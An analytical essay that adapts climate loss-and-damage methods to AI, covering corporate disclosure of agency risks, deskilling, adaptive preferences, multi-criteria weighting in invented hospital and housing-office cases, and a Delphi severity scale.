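Changes in the speed of research don't show whether a lab has lost control of it, because a lab could speed up while keeping control or lose control of a project that is making no progress. Google's October report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of the Gemini models, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

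The closest these companies come to a drill is a survey question from OpenAI, which asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. Switching the agents off would evidently hurt, but the trade was hypothetical and nobody had to do the work without them.

### What large companies disclose

Companies outside the AI industry publish much less. *Unmitigated?* examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, collected in early 2026. Of the 100 largest, 41 acknowledged discrimination as an AI risk, but only four acknowledged loss of human agency. All four were in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and web search. None of the 21 banks, insurers and other financial companies in the top 100 mentioned loss of human agency.

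An estimated 0.4 per cent of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledge the risk. These are the same four companies, because none of the 100 sampled from the lower ranks acknowledged it. The upper limit of the 95 per cent interval is 3.1 per cent, so about 30 companies might acknowledge the risk.

Even these percentages are weak evidence about control. A company could count as acknowledging the risk with a single sentence that described no response. A company may also manage a risk without publishing anything, perhaps to protect a competitive advantage, or publish a statement and do nothing. The sample also leaves out several developers of the most capable AI systems because they were not publicly listed. The percentages are good evidence only that outsiders can't learn from company documents whether firms are losing control.

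Some companies acknowledged related problems under other headings. Among the 100 largest, 19 per cent acknowledged problems with understanding or explaining AI decisions, which relates to the first of the four abilities, and 6 per cent acknowledged overreliance or unsafe use. Seventy-one reported some measure against AI risk, but rarely in enough detail for the researchers to match it to a particular risk.

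### The missing time series

The main thing missing is a record that tracks the same institutions over many years, and it is unclear whether anyone keeps one that covers all four abilities. Agencies may have parts of such a record in their appeal files and outage logs, but a ten-year fall in the appeal rate alone wouldn't show whether decisions improved or people gave up appealing.

A regulator could begin by listing the decisions that AI makes or recommends in each institution, when each system came into use and who has the authority to switch it off. Every quarter, the institution would report how many appeals it received, refused to hear and upheld, along with the dates of warnings, suspensions and corrections. Once a year, an auditor would run the prediction test, plant errors, have a random sample of cases decided again and hold a drill. The definitions should stay the same from year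 to year, even if they are slightly awkward, because changing them would make results from different years impossible to compare.

Climate policy suggests that reporting can improve behaviour. *Unmitigated?* cites research showing that British listed companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers after a rule made them report their emissions. But reporting can also prompt useless changes. If a regulator treated a low override rate as a failure, managers could tell staff to overturn a few decisions a week, and the rate would rise with no gain in control. Tests that use planted errors are harder to game, as long as staff can't recognise the errors as planted.

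Small institutions will get imprecise results, as they do with tests of skill. If the housing office's staff catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the rate is 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent. The office could detect a collapse in attention, but to detect a gradual decline it would need to pool its results or collect them over several years.

Measurements from before the software arrives are the most likely to be lost. A town that plans to buy a ranking system next spring can still time its staff as they rank applicants by hand this winter. Once the system is in place, the town would have to reconstruct that baseline from old case files and by asking the people who used to do the work, while some of them are still there.

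## Telling a loss from a welcome or chosen change

Suppose a drill shows that the housing office's staff can now rank only 50 applications a week by hand, down from 200. They may reply that ranking by hand was dull, that they were glad to stop, and that families now hear back sooner. The drill measured a drop in ability, but climate policy counts something as a loss only if people value it.

### Consent and benefit

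The analogy with climate change is weakest here, because the man with the job offer chose to open the chatbot, whereas the islanders had no way to refuse the warming.

In response to the argument that cultures are always changing anyway, Serdeczny and colleagues say that ordinary cultural change tends to be a side effect of something that may benefit the people affected, such as economic development or access to markets. Climate victims, they observe, rarely share in the benefits of fossil fuels. By that standard, much of what people give up to AI looks like ordinary cultural change, and an assessor would be mistaken to record it as loss and damage.

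But the same software can be a loss for one group and a welcome or chosen change for another. Even if the staff asked for the ranking system, the families on the housing list had no more say over it than the islanders had over the sea. An assessor therefore has to ask about consent and benefit for each item and each group, rather than once for AI as a whole.

### The case for letting skills go

A sceptic can say that people have always abandoned skills and have mostly been right to. The economist Autor (2024) lists farriery, typesetting and fur-trapping among the kinds of expertise that once paid well but no longer do. Over the same period, new technology created a need for software engineers and oncologists. The philosopher Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, describes how sailors gave up an older, more detailed reading of the stars when they adopted sextants, then gave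 up sextants for satellite navigation. Individual sailors knew less after each change, but navigation improved.

Losing a skill can also open a trade to more people. Appiah retells the sociologist Richard Sennett's account of a Boston bakery, where Greek men in the 1970s judged the bread by eye and nose, burned their arms on the ovens and strained their backs. By the 1990s the bakers worked from a touch screen, and a mixed group of men and women could do the job.

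The blogger carlolc argues in *No, AI won't deskill students* that losing an ability counts as deskilling only if people still need it. By that test, calculators didn't deskill us, even though hardly anyone can now do long division on paper with much confidence. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) combined 53 studies. On tests taken without calculators, students who had used them in class were no worse at calculation than those who hadn't, and they were better at solving problems. There was too little data to tell whether the skills lasted.

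Satellite navigation is a harder case, and the sceptic can concede the facts. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which habitual users had poorer spatial memory, which also declined faster over three years. Few of those users would go back to paper maps. Margondai and colleagues also cite a review of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. (Healthier people may simply use more technology.)

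The sceptic is right about much of this, because a register that listed every abandoned skill would be full of entries like long division, and nobody would have a reason to read it. The argument is weaker where people did not really choose to give up a skill, or where they still need it.

### How free the choice is

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) describes how an optional tool can become a practical necessity. AI lets some people work faster and produce more, employers come to expect the same from everyone, and people who decline the tool fall behind.

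People can also get stuck without any employer pushing them. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, shows how in a mathematical model. In its simplest version, the value of a person's work is

$$\pi_{\text{unaided}} = s, \qquad \pi_{\text{AI}} = b$$

where $s$ is the person's skill, from 0 to 1, and $b$ is what AI-assisted work is worth, whoever does it. Skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI. From time to time, people compare their results with a colleague's and tend to copy whoever is doing better.

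Suppose $b$ is 0.6. Skilled people produce work worth nearly 1, so few of them use AI. Then a period of low prices raises $b$ to 1.2, most people switch to AI, and their skills fade. When the low prices end and $b$ returns to 0.6, anyone who goes back to unaided work starts with almost no skill and does worse than the AI users for a while, so most people don't go back. In Lambiotte's simulations, 15 time units of low prices had no lasting effect, while 17 or more left the population relying on AI in every run. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months. Nobody was forced to switch, but nearly everyone ends up doing work worth 0.6 instead of almost 1.

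Lambiotte has not calibrated the model against data, and the people in it copy one another without looking ahead. The trap also disappears if AI-assisted work stays more valuable than expert work, which may well be the usual case while AI keeps improving. Still, the model is a good reason not to treat people's choice of AI, or their continued use of it, as proof that they welcome the result.

### People who never had the skill

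Future trainees can't consent to giving up a skill that nobody taught them. If AI keeps supplying the answers, medical trainees may miss the difficult cases from which they would have learned to diagnose. The review *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, 2025) calls this "upskilling inhibition". Rousse and Scapini (2026) find that AI so far appears to erode the entry-level work through which people developed the judgement they need to guide AI.

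The calculator studies took place in classes that still taught mathematics in the traditional way, and the Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* says that calculators help provided that pupils also learn mental methods. This evidence is about using a tool alongside practice, so it offers little reassurance about a law firm where the tool has replaced practice.

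The sceptic can reply that nobody asked today's children whether they wanted to grow up without learning to shoe horses, and recording that as a loss to them would be odd. On this view, lack of consent matters only if the trainees would have had some use for the skill.

One use of a skill is checking the AI's work. Appiah reports that programmers with an AI assistant spent less time writing code and more time assessing it, but adds that this kind of collaboration requires people who know what they are doing. The ability to spot a bad clause in a lease passes carlolc's own test of whether people still need it, as long as the software sometimes writes bad clauses. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) warns that an organisation may not notice that its staff lack such judgement until a genuinely new problem arises.

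Evidence that people are losing the ability to check AI answers is still thin. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and infers that this ability eroded even on straightforward problems. But the inference relies on how confident people felt, and people may become less confident because they have learned how often AI is wrong. Other software may also take over much of the checking, in which case people could need this skill as rarely as they now need long division.

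Not everyone needs to keep a skill that is useful only in an emergency. The US Naval Academy brought back basic celestial navigation after years of neglect because an enemy could jam satellite signals, but Appiah notes that a few proficient sailors may be enough for a fleet. In such cases, the item to record is the group's reserve of the skill. It is a loss if nobody in the fleet can navigate by the stars, but it may not be one if a particular sailor can't.

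### Four questions for the assessor

The questions below are a proposal. The scientist's case comes from Appiah, and the other examples are invented.

| Question | Points to a loss | Points to a welcome or chosen change |
|---|---|---|
| What would have happened without AI? | A similar town without the software can still rank 200 applications a week by hand | Paralegals draft fewer leases from scratch, with or without AI, because a new law prescribes a standard form |
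| Who chose, and could they have refused without losing a job or a market? | A translator corrects machine translations because no agency she can find pays for anything else | A shopkeeper lets software sort her receipts and could go back to doing it herself next month |
| Do the gains go to those who bear the loss, and do they replace the same thing? | Families lose the explanation of their ranking, and the office saves on wages | A scientist who struggles with English has a chatbot smooth the wording of ethics forms, and submits clearer ones |
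| Can the loss be undone, and at what cost? | The last lawyer who could teach juniors to draft unaided has retired | Two weeks of practice bring the paralegals almost back to their old scores |

The question about life without AI requires the same comparison as the skilling effect. If the skill would have disappeared even without AI, people may still have lost something, but AI didn't cause the loss.

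People can lose something through a change they chose. Someone who emigrates for a better job loses the chance to see their parents every week, even if they would make the same choice again. Their consent does affect whether anybody owes them anything, so the register should record that the loss was chosen. To find out how free the choice was, the assessor can ask whether anyone refused the software and what happened to them. It also matters who encouraged people to use it. Margondai and colleagues point out that many companies design AI products to keep people engaged, whereas nobody designed a calculator to maximise the time people spend with it.

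The bakery shows why the question about gains has two parts. The bread was still good, so customers lost little. But the new workers knew they weren't really bakers, and good bread doesn't make up for that loss. Some of the gains also went to other people, because the jobs were open to more workers, though at lower wages. Matt Beane, who teaches at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Communications of the ACM that when skills disappeared in the past, people whose jobs had centred on those skills had fewer opportunities and usually lower pay.

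Switching the software off is rarely enough to undo a loss. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for what remains when an organisation removes an AI system and finds that it no longer has the staff, tacit knowledge or confidence to do the work. People relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, as Margondai and colleagues accept, but a hospital can't wait for its doctors to practise during an outage. Any estimate of how hard a loss is to reverse should therefore include how long the reversal takes and what goes wrong in the meantime.

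Lambiotte's model suggests that the difficulty of returning to unaided work depends more on how fast people relearn than on how fast they forget. With one set of assumptions, people return only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32 of an expert's. Doubling the speed of relearning raises that threshold to 0.49, which makes a return easier. Slower forgetting doesn't change the threshold, but a period of low prices then has to last longer to trap people.

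It seems reasonable for the assessor to leave a change out of the register if the people affected got the same thing back in another way, or if they gave it up freely, could easily recover it and don't want it back. The shopkeeper's receipts meet both conditions, but the families' missing explanation meets neither, however pleased the staff are.

### Gross and net recording

A gross entry records what people lost, and a net entry subtracts what they gained. The comparison of the islanders' incomes was a kind of net figure, though it counted only money.

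Netting a loss against a gain can be useful when both are of the same kind. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Appiah contrasts this with a study that pooled data from 24,000 patients, in which AI assistance raised detection by roughly 20 per cent. Suppose both figures are right and apply to the same doctors, so that with AI they find an adenoma in about 34 per cent of procedures. If a hospital uses the software in four out of five procedures, about 33 more patients per 1,000 learn they have an adenoma, after subtracting the loss. If it uses the software in fewer than about half, the net effect is negative.

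Both figures are uncertain. The Polish fall is contested, and Margondai and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which software of this type didn't improve detection. But even if the net gain of 33 were right, a manager who saw only that number wouldn't know that 60 fewer patients per 1,000 would get a diagnosis while the software was down.

In most cases the gains and losses also differ in kind or go to different people. An invented record for the housing office might look like this:

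| Who | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Families on the list | An explanation of their ranking, and a way to have it corrected | An answer in two days instead of six weeks |
| Staff | Practice at weighing one family's needs against another's | Fewer evenings of overtime |
| The town | The ability to rank 150 of the 200 applications a week it once handled by hand | The capacity to process 900 a week with the software |

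To combine the gains and losses into one number, someone would have to decide how many days of waiting an explanation is worth, and whether the staff's free evenings can make up for what the families lost. Those are decisions for the town, and a net figure would hide them. It would also hide the difference between an office where nothing changed and one where a large loss cancelled a large gain. The gains and losses may also last for different lengths of time. If the supplier doubles its price and the town cancels the contract, the gains end at once, but the staff still can't rank 200 applications.

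Separate columns for losses and gains also address the sceptic's point, because a register of losses alone would make every new tool look harmful. At one of the pulp mills that the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff studied in the 1980s, operators stopped judging pulp by touch but gained time to anticipate problems. One said that just sitting and thinking had become part of the job. An assessor who recorded only that operators no longer judged pulp by touch would misdescribe how their work changed.

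### Witnesses who don't miss what they lost

Serdeczny and colleagues write that only what people perceive as valuable will register as lost or damaged. This rule works well for the islanders, who remember their island, but badly for a trainee who has never drafted a lease unaided, or for a man who has relied on a chatbot for so long that he no longer wants to decide alone. In these cases, the loss may have damaged the judgement that the assessor wants to consult.

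Philosophers discuss a similar problem called adaptive preferences, which people form in response to what is available to them. Elster's chapter *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) uses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If all that matters is whether the fox gets what he wants, he loses nothing by being kept from the grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him. The foreword to Elster's *Sour Grapes* adds that if people's preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them.

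LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, describes Amartya Sen's argument that a hungry, ill and homeless person may still report being happy after learning to expect little. Sen therefore rejects happiness as the measure of how well someone's life is going. The text also describes Martha Nussbaum's related concern with people who don't want important capabilities because of injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit.

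Most contented AI users' preference for delegating seems closer to unreflective habit than to the reaction of the fox, who wanted the grapes and failed to get them. Under a stricter test from Margondai and colleagues, a person shows what they call preference inversion if she prefers to go on delegating, can no longer do the task adequately unaided, and discounts or denies the loss. The last condition could become circular if the assessor decides that anyone who isn't upset must be in denial. A fairer way to apply it would be to ask people to predict their score before an unaided test. A paralegal who predicts 80 and scores 50 has not understood what she gave up, but if she predicts 50, scores 50 and doesn't mind, her preference is informed.

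There are good reasons not to dismiss what people say too quickly. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the test is how the person appraises them. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that few commentators would disregard such preferences altogether. LibreTexts also lists mistakes that the philosopher Serene Khader warns against, and each has a counterpart with AI. An assessor may blame a translator's psychology when the real constraint is a lack of other work. They may see a warped preference in a paralegal who has sensibly traded some skill for time with her children. Or they may fail to recognise that working well with a chatbot is itself a skill.

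Some people who depend on AI still notice its effects on them. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), which asked young adults about dependence on chatbots, one participant had noticed their coding skills starting to atrophy, and people who knew dependent users described a similar decline. Subtler changes may be harder to notice. Hedoin suggests in *AI and Individuality* that a loss is easy to see when it affects a skill we know we have, but that AI may also change how people come to make ideas their own.

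The problem gets worse as staff leave, because a housing officer who joins after the software arrives will think it normal that no one can explain a ranking. Fisheries scientists call a similar effect a shifting baseline. Each generation takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal, so nobody sees how far they have fallen over a century.

An assessor can look for better-placed witnesses, but each kind has its own bias.

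*Former practitioners* know what the work involved. A retired housing officer might remember that ranking applications by hand let her notice when a family had left something important off the form. But she may have forgotten the backlog, or may want to believe her old job mattered. The assessor should therefore ask her about things that old case files can confirm.

*Comparison groups* still have the skill and can say whether they value it. But staff in a town without the software may defend hand ranking only because they have never tried anything else, and such towns will become harder to find. In large surveys, comparing what different groups want helps. LibreTexts cites research by Tania Burchardt on British sixteen-year-olds who were all able to stay in full-time education. Whether they stayed depended heavily on past deprivation, which suggests that their background had shaped what they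 wanted. If trainees at firms with AI care much less about drafting unaided than similar trainees elsewhere, an assessor has some reason to suspect that working with AI has shaped what they want.

Testimony recorded before a change does not fade as memory does. *AI as Teammate* (2026) calls deskilling the most visible of the harms to medical trainees it discusses, because earlier assessments show that the trainees were once competent. Interviews held before the software arrives could similarly show what people valued. For people who never learned the skill, the assessor would have to use testimony from their predecessors. People interviewed beforehand would also not know what the software would offer, so their fears might be wrong.

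The most useful witnesses may be current staff who have tried both ways of working. LibreTexts recommends that anyone who suspects adaptive preferences discuss them with the people concerned rather than simply overrule them. The housing office could have its newer staff rank applications by hand for two weeks, taught by a retired officer, and then ask what they would want to keep. If they still say they don't miss ranking by hand, the assessor should believe them about their own work. But the staff can't answer for the families, who lost something different and may want it back.

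## Valuing losses without money

Suppose the town can afford to restore only one thing next year. It could pay the housing office's staff to practise ranking applicants by hand, or pay someone to explain rankings to the families. Somebody has to decide which loss is worse without a price for either.

### Ranking losses that share no unit

Losses like these are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit, including money, can measure them. Serdeczny and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who illustrates it with a child and a beach holiday. If one unit measured the value of both, losing a child would be a much larger loss of the same kind as losing a holiday. Most parents would say that the two losses differ in kind.

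Chang argues that things without a common unit can still be better or worse than each other. Fankhauser and colleagues conclude otherwise when they call some items "incomparable" because people can't express the value of one in terms of the other. But people can rank such items by importance, as any parent could rank the child above the holiday. They can also compare them imprecisely, for example by saying that one loss is much worse than another without claiming that it is four times worse. People make such comparisons in ordinary life. Serdeczny and colleagues cite work by the economists Akerlof and Kranton on people who choose what suits their identity, even if they can then afford less.

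A comparison also needs what Chang calls a "covering consideration", the respect in which one thing is better or worse than another. A lost tradition and a damaged road may be impossible to compare by their effect on the national economy, but roughly comparable by their effect on life in a village. The town can't answer its question until someone specifies the covering consideration. The missing explanation is probably the worse loss if the consideration is fairness to applicants, but the staff's lost practice is worse if it is keeping the office open when the software fails.

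Whether something has a price can also depend on who values it. Serdeczny and colleagues mention Bavarian villagers with a strong attachment to a particular hill. The villagers might regard its value as inseparable from the hill itself, or they might name a higher price than they would for a plot of the same size that meant nothing to them. The paralegal's firm can hire someone else who drafts equally well, so for the firm her skill has a rough price, a salary, but she can't replace being good at her own job by hiring someone. An assessor should therefore record whose valuation an entry contains, and may need to include two.

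### Four methods and what they can handle

The UN's 2013 technical paper offers four methods for valuing non-economic losses. *Economic valuation* puts a sum of money on the loss, for instance by asking people what they would pay to avoid it. *Multi-criteria analysis* scores options on several criteria and combines the scores using stated weights. A *composite risk index* merges several indicators into one number, such as a score for how badly an outage would affect each hospital in a region. *Qualitative and semi-quantitative assessment* describes losses in words or grades them, typically from low to high.

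Non-economic losses are often incommensurable, and their value often depends on context. Serdeczny and colleagues checked how each method handles these two features and how easily its results could be compared with those of an economic assessment.

| Method | Incommensurable value | Value that depends on context | Comparison with economic assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic valuation | Incompatible | Depends on the scale of the assessment, and usually works better at a small scale | Easy, if the context stays the same |
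| Multi-criteria analysis | Compatible, if the criteria suit it | Compatible, if all criteria use the same scale | Feasible, with several measures |
| Composite risk index | Compatible, if the indicators and weights suit it | Compatible, if all criteria use the same scale | Feasible, if the index measures risk to something that non-economic losses affect, such as well-being |
| Qualitative and semi-quantitative | Compatible | Compatible, if all measures use the same scale | Difficult |

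"Scale" here means the level of the assessment, such as a village or a country. If a rural community values its traditional knowledge at $100 a year, an analyst who uses that figure for the whole country assumes that people in cities would value it equally. Analysts can make the same mistake with AI, even if they use weights instead of money. A hospital two hours from the next one has more reason to keep staff who can work through an AI outage than a hospital with three others across town, so neither should copy the other's weights.

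Serdeczny and colleagues argue that a loss needs a price only if the figure has to go into a cost-benefit analysis or a total for all climate damage, though officials often believe they must either price a loss or ignore it. If a community ranks its traditional knowledge highly, planners know to build on it without knowing its worth in dollars. For such decisions, Serdeczny and colleagues expect descriptions and grades to be more useful than the other three methods. The housing office doesn't need prices either if it only wants to know which procedures to preserve. It may be enough for the staff and the families to rank the procedures separately, and if the two rankings agree at the top, the office doesn't need to calculate anything.

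Weights become useful when a choice improves some things and worsens others, and the people affected disagree about it.

### An invented hospital

A hospital has AI software that helps doctors find growths. Under option A, doctors use it in every procedure. Under option B, they work without it one day in five to stay in practice. The invented scores below describe the results expected in five years, from 0, the worst the hospital thinks possible, to 100, the best. Unaided skill falls to 0 under option A, which is far worse than anything in the colonoscopy studies but keeps the arithmetic simple.

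| Criterion | Weight | A: AI in every procedure | B: one day in five unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of growths | 0.5 | 100 | 80 |
| Unaided skill | 0.2 | 0 | 70 |
| Staff discretion | 0.1 | 20 | 60 |
| Capacity during an outage | 0.1 | 0 | 80 |
| Cost (100 is cheapest) | 0.1 | 100 | 60 |
| Weighted total | | 62 | 74 |

Each total is the sum of the scores multiplied by their weights:

$$V_A = 0.5(100)+0.2(0)+0.1(20)+0.1(0)+0.1(100) = 62$$

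$$V_B = 0.5(80)+0.2(70)+0.1(60)+0.1(80)+0.1(60) = 74$$

Option B wins, but someone may think that detection deserves more than half the weight. Let $w$ be the weight on detection, and let the other four criteria share the rest in the same proportions as before. Then

$$V_A = 24 + 76w, \qquad V_B = 68 + 12w$$

The totals are equal when $w$ is 0.6875, so option A scores higher once detection weighs more than about 0.69. Chang's imprecise comparisons have a practical use here, because the committee doesn't have to agree on whether detection deserves 0.5 or 0.6. If everyone thinks the figure is below two thirds, and accepts the proportions among the other criteria, the hospital can choose option B.

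Often they won't agree even on that. Here are four sets of weights that different people in the hospital might choose, applied to the same scores:

| Who sets the weights | Detection | Unaided skill | Discretion | Outage | Cost | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical director | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 62 | 74 |
| Senior doctors | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52 | 73 |
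| Patients' representative | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 81 | 77 |
| Finance director | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 80 | 71 |

All four agree on the facts, including that option B finds fewer growths and that option A leaves the hospital helpless in an outage, but they still split two against two. Whoever sets the weights therefore makes much of the decision, and a report that printed only "62 against 74" would not show who that was. The hospital should fix the weights before anyone sees a total, and publish them with the name of the group that chose them.

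Serdeczny and colleagues recommend comparing ways of adapting to climate change by their effect on an objective that the community defines. A hospital has several communities. Today's patients bear the risk of option B, since a doctor may miss a growth on an unaided day. Option B would most benefit patients who arrive during an outage some years from now, and they have no seat on the committee. It would be reasonable to ask someone to speak for them, though that person would be guessing what they want.

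A weight also has meaning only relative to the scale it multiplies. If an analyst redefines 0 on detection as the worse of the two options instead of the worst possible result, option B's detection score drops from 80 to 0 and its total from 74 to 34. Option A then wins, although no patient's chances have changed. The analyst's mistake is keeping the weight at 0.5. The step from 0 to 100 now covers only a fifth of its former range, so detection should count for a fifth as much relative to the other criteria. With that correction, option B wins again. People who set weights should therefore answer a concrete question, such as how much they would give up to go from B's detection rate to A's, rather than how important detection is.

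A deeper objection is that weights bring back a common unit. The medical director's weights set an exchange rate, with 10 points of detection making up for 25 points of unaided skill. Serdeczny and colleagues would answer that the criteria are comparable only with respect to a stated objective. That seems a fair defence for one decision in one hospital, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks no gain in detection could justify having no staff able to work in an outage. To address that concern, the hospital can set a minimum score before adding up the weighted scores. If capacity during an outage must score at least 50, option A is ruled out whatever the weights.

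### Losses that build up through staff turnover

The scores in the example are for five years ahead because scores for one year ahead would have made option A look better than it is. Most of the doctors who learned without AI would still be at the hospital after one year, so it would seem to have lost almost nothing.

In a second invented case, a hospital has 20 clinicians who can work unaided. Two of them leave each year, and the hospital replaces them with people who trained only with AI and never learned to work without it. After five years, ten of the original 20 remain, though nobody's skill has declined. An assessor who tested the same individuals every six months would report no loss, yet the hospital has lost half of its ability to work without AI.

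The number left after $t$ years is

$$U_t = 20 - 2t$$

This assumes that everyone who leaves belongs to the older group, as they would if they were retiring. If departures were spread evenly over all 20 staff, about 12 of the original group would remain after five years and about seven, rather than none, after ten. An assessor can check staff records to see which pattern is closer.

The harm isn't proportional to the number of clinicians lost. If the hospital needs eight such clinicians to keep going through an outage, it can still do so after six years, when twelve have left and eight remain, but not a year later, when only six remain. A register should therefore record the number remaining, the rate of decline and the minimum needed, because a yearly entry of "two fewer than last year" would look equally harmless every time.

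Losses can also build up across institutions. Five neighbouring hospitals might each let their reserve shrink because they expect to borrow staff from the others, and each hospital's own register would still look acceptable. If all five use the same supplier, one outage would hit them together and none would have staff to lend.

Traditional knowledge can disappear in a similar way, when the people who have it can no longer pass it on. Serdeczny and colleagues describe the Grassy Narrows Ojibwa of western Ontario, whom the authorities moved from their homelands to give them government services. Life on the old reserve had depended on where people lived in relation to one another, on close social bonds, and on myth and ritual. After the move, social cohesion broke down, and addiction, suicide and violence spread. The adults presumably still remembered the old way of life, but they had lost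 the place and the relationships through which children would have learned it.

A hospital's staffing problem is trivial beside the Ojibwa's loss of their homeland, and the two are alike only in how knowledge stops being handed on. The comparison still helps show that the hospital needs to protect the training of new clinicians. Testing the remaining ten clinicians every year does not train an eleventh, who needs unaided cases and someone to supervise them. The hospital can provide both while it has experienced staff, whereas the Ojibwa could not replace a lost homeland. Option B's unaided day would also help train newcomers if they took part in it.

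### Counting each loss once

The hospital's five criteria may already contain a double count. Unaided skill has a weight of 0.2 and capacity during an outage has 0.1, but one reason to want unaided skill is to be able to work during an outage. Suppose that is the only reason. Then the skill shouldn't have a separate line, and its weight goes to the other four criteria in proportion. The totals become

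$$V_A = \frac{62}{0.8} = 77.5, \qquad V_B = \frac{74-14}{0.8} = 75$$

and option A wins. A bookkeeping mistake would have decided the matter. If the skill also helps doctors notice when the software is wrong on an ordinary day, or if they value it as part of being a doctor, it deserves a line of its own, but its weight should reflect only those further reasons.

Four rules, which are a proposal, would catch most cases of this kind:

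1. If one loss matters only because it leads to another, enter the second and mention the first as its cause. To find out, ask whether anyone would still mind the first loss if the second were prevented by other means.
2. Decide whether an item belongs to a person or to a group. A clinician's own test score and the hospital's number of capable clinicians can both appear, but nobody should add them together.
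3. Don't enter the full loss and also the full cost of repairing it. If a year of retraining restores the skill, what people lose is the year, the effort of retraining and whatever goes wrong in the meantime.
4. Don't enter a loss a second time as a missing benefit. "Staff can't work in an outage" and "patients no longer have a service that works in an outage" are one loss described from two sides, unless patients say they lost something more, such as confidence in the hospital.

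The rules matter only when someone combines entries. A register that people read one entry at a time can tolerate some overlap, as long as each entry names the others it overlaps with. Here is an invented entry for the hospital with the shrinking staff:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item of loss | The ability to carry out the procedure without AI |
| Who has lost it | The hospital, on which patients in the district depend |
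| Baseline | 20 clinicians passed an unaided test in 2026, and a similar hospital without the software has kept 19 of its 20 |
| Latest measurement | Ten passed in 2031 |
| Trend and minimum | Two fewer each year, with eight needed during an outage |
| Causes | AI in every procedure, and training posts without unaided cases |
| Reversibility | Ten people can still teach, and a newcomer needs about a year of supervised practice |
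| Importance | The senior doctors ranked it first of six losses and the patients' panel ranked it third, and neither group gave a figure |
| Overlaps with | Individual test scores, and cancelled procedures during outages |
| Gains, listed separately | More growths found while the software is running |
| Testimony | A clinician who joined in 2029 says that she wouldn't know where to look if the screen marked nothing |
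| Confidence | High for the number of clinicians, low for the time retraining would take |

The importance field records the doctors' and patients' rankings separately and does not average them. An average would rank the loss second, where neither group placed it, and would hide their disagreement.

### One scale for deaths, dollars and democracy

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026, shows what can happen when a single scale covers every kind of harm. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. From September to November 2025, 272 experts rated the severity of only those risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was.

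The scale defined each level in ten areas. Three of them are enough to show the difficulty:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
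| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Each row of the scale equates different kinds of harm, so interference in an election ranks with a loss of $10,000. The scale also implies a dollar value for a life, but that value differs between levels. The "substantial" level starts at one casualty or $1 million, while the "catastrophic" level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. The researchers didn't intend anyone to use the scale for such conversions, but an expert who compares a deadly risk with an expensive one has to rely on them.

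Saeri and colleagues doubt that the levels are equivalent and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong beside more than 100 million deaths rather than one million. They also suspect that experts could picture the thresholds more easily for risks such as cyberattacks than for gradual social change. Before the study began, six experts tested the scale, and the researchers then raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion fits no level. The researchers argue that they needed some scale to compare such different harms, and that agreeing on a better one would take a separate Delphi study.

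The more serious problem is that none of the areas covers lost agency. The other seven are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, and privacy. Rights and democratic norms come closest, but a hospital whose staff can no longer work without AI hasn't violated anyone's rights. Experts who rated "loss of human agency and autonomy" therefore had to treat it as some other kind of harm. In the published comments, one cited losses of more than $10,000 from uses of AI that erode agency, and another cited suicides linked to daily reliance on AI for emotional support. These may be real harms, but they don't measure how much agency anyone has lost.

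Of the 272 experts, 127 reported expertise in loss of agency, making it one of the risks that the largest numbers felt able to judge. Experts did not rate it among the five most severe risks. On average, they gave it a 5 to 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. This figure summarises what the experts believed, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The missing column could have the opposite effect, so it is hard to say whether the figure is too high or too low.

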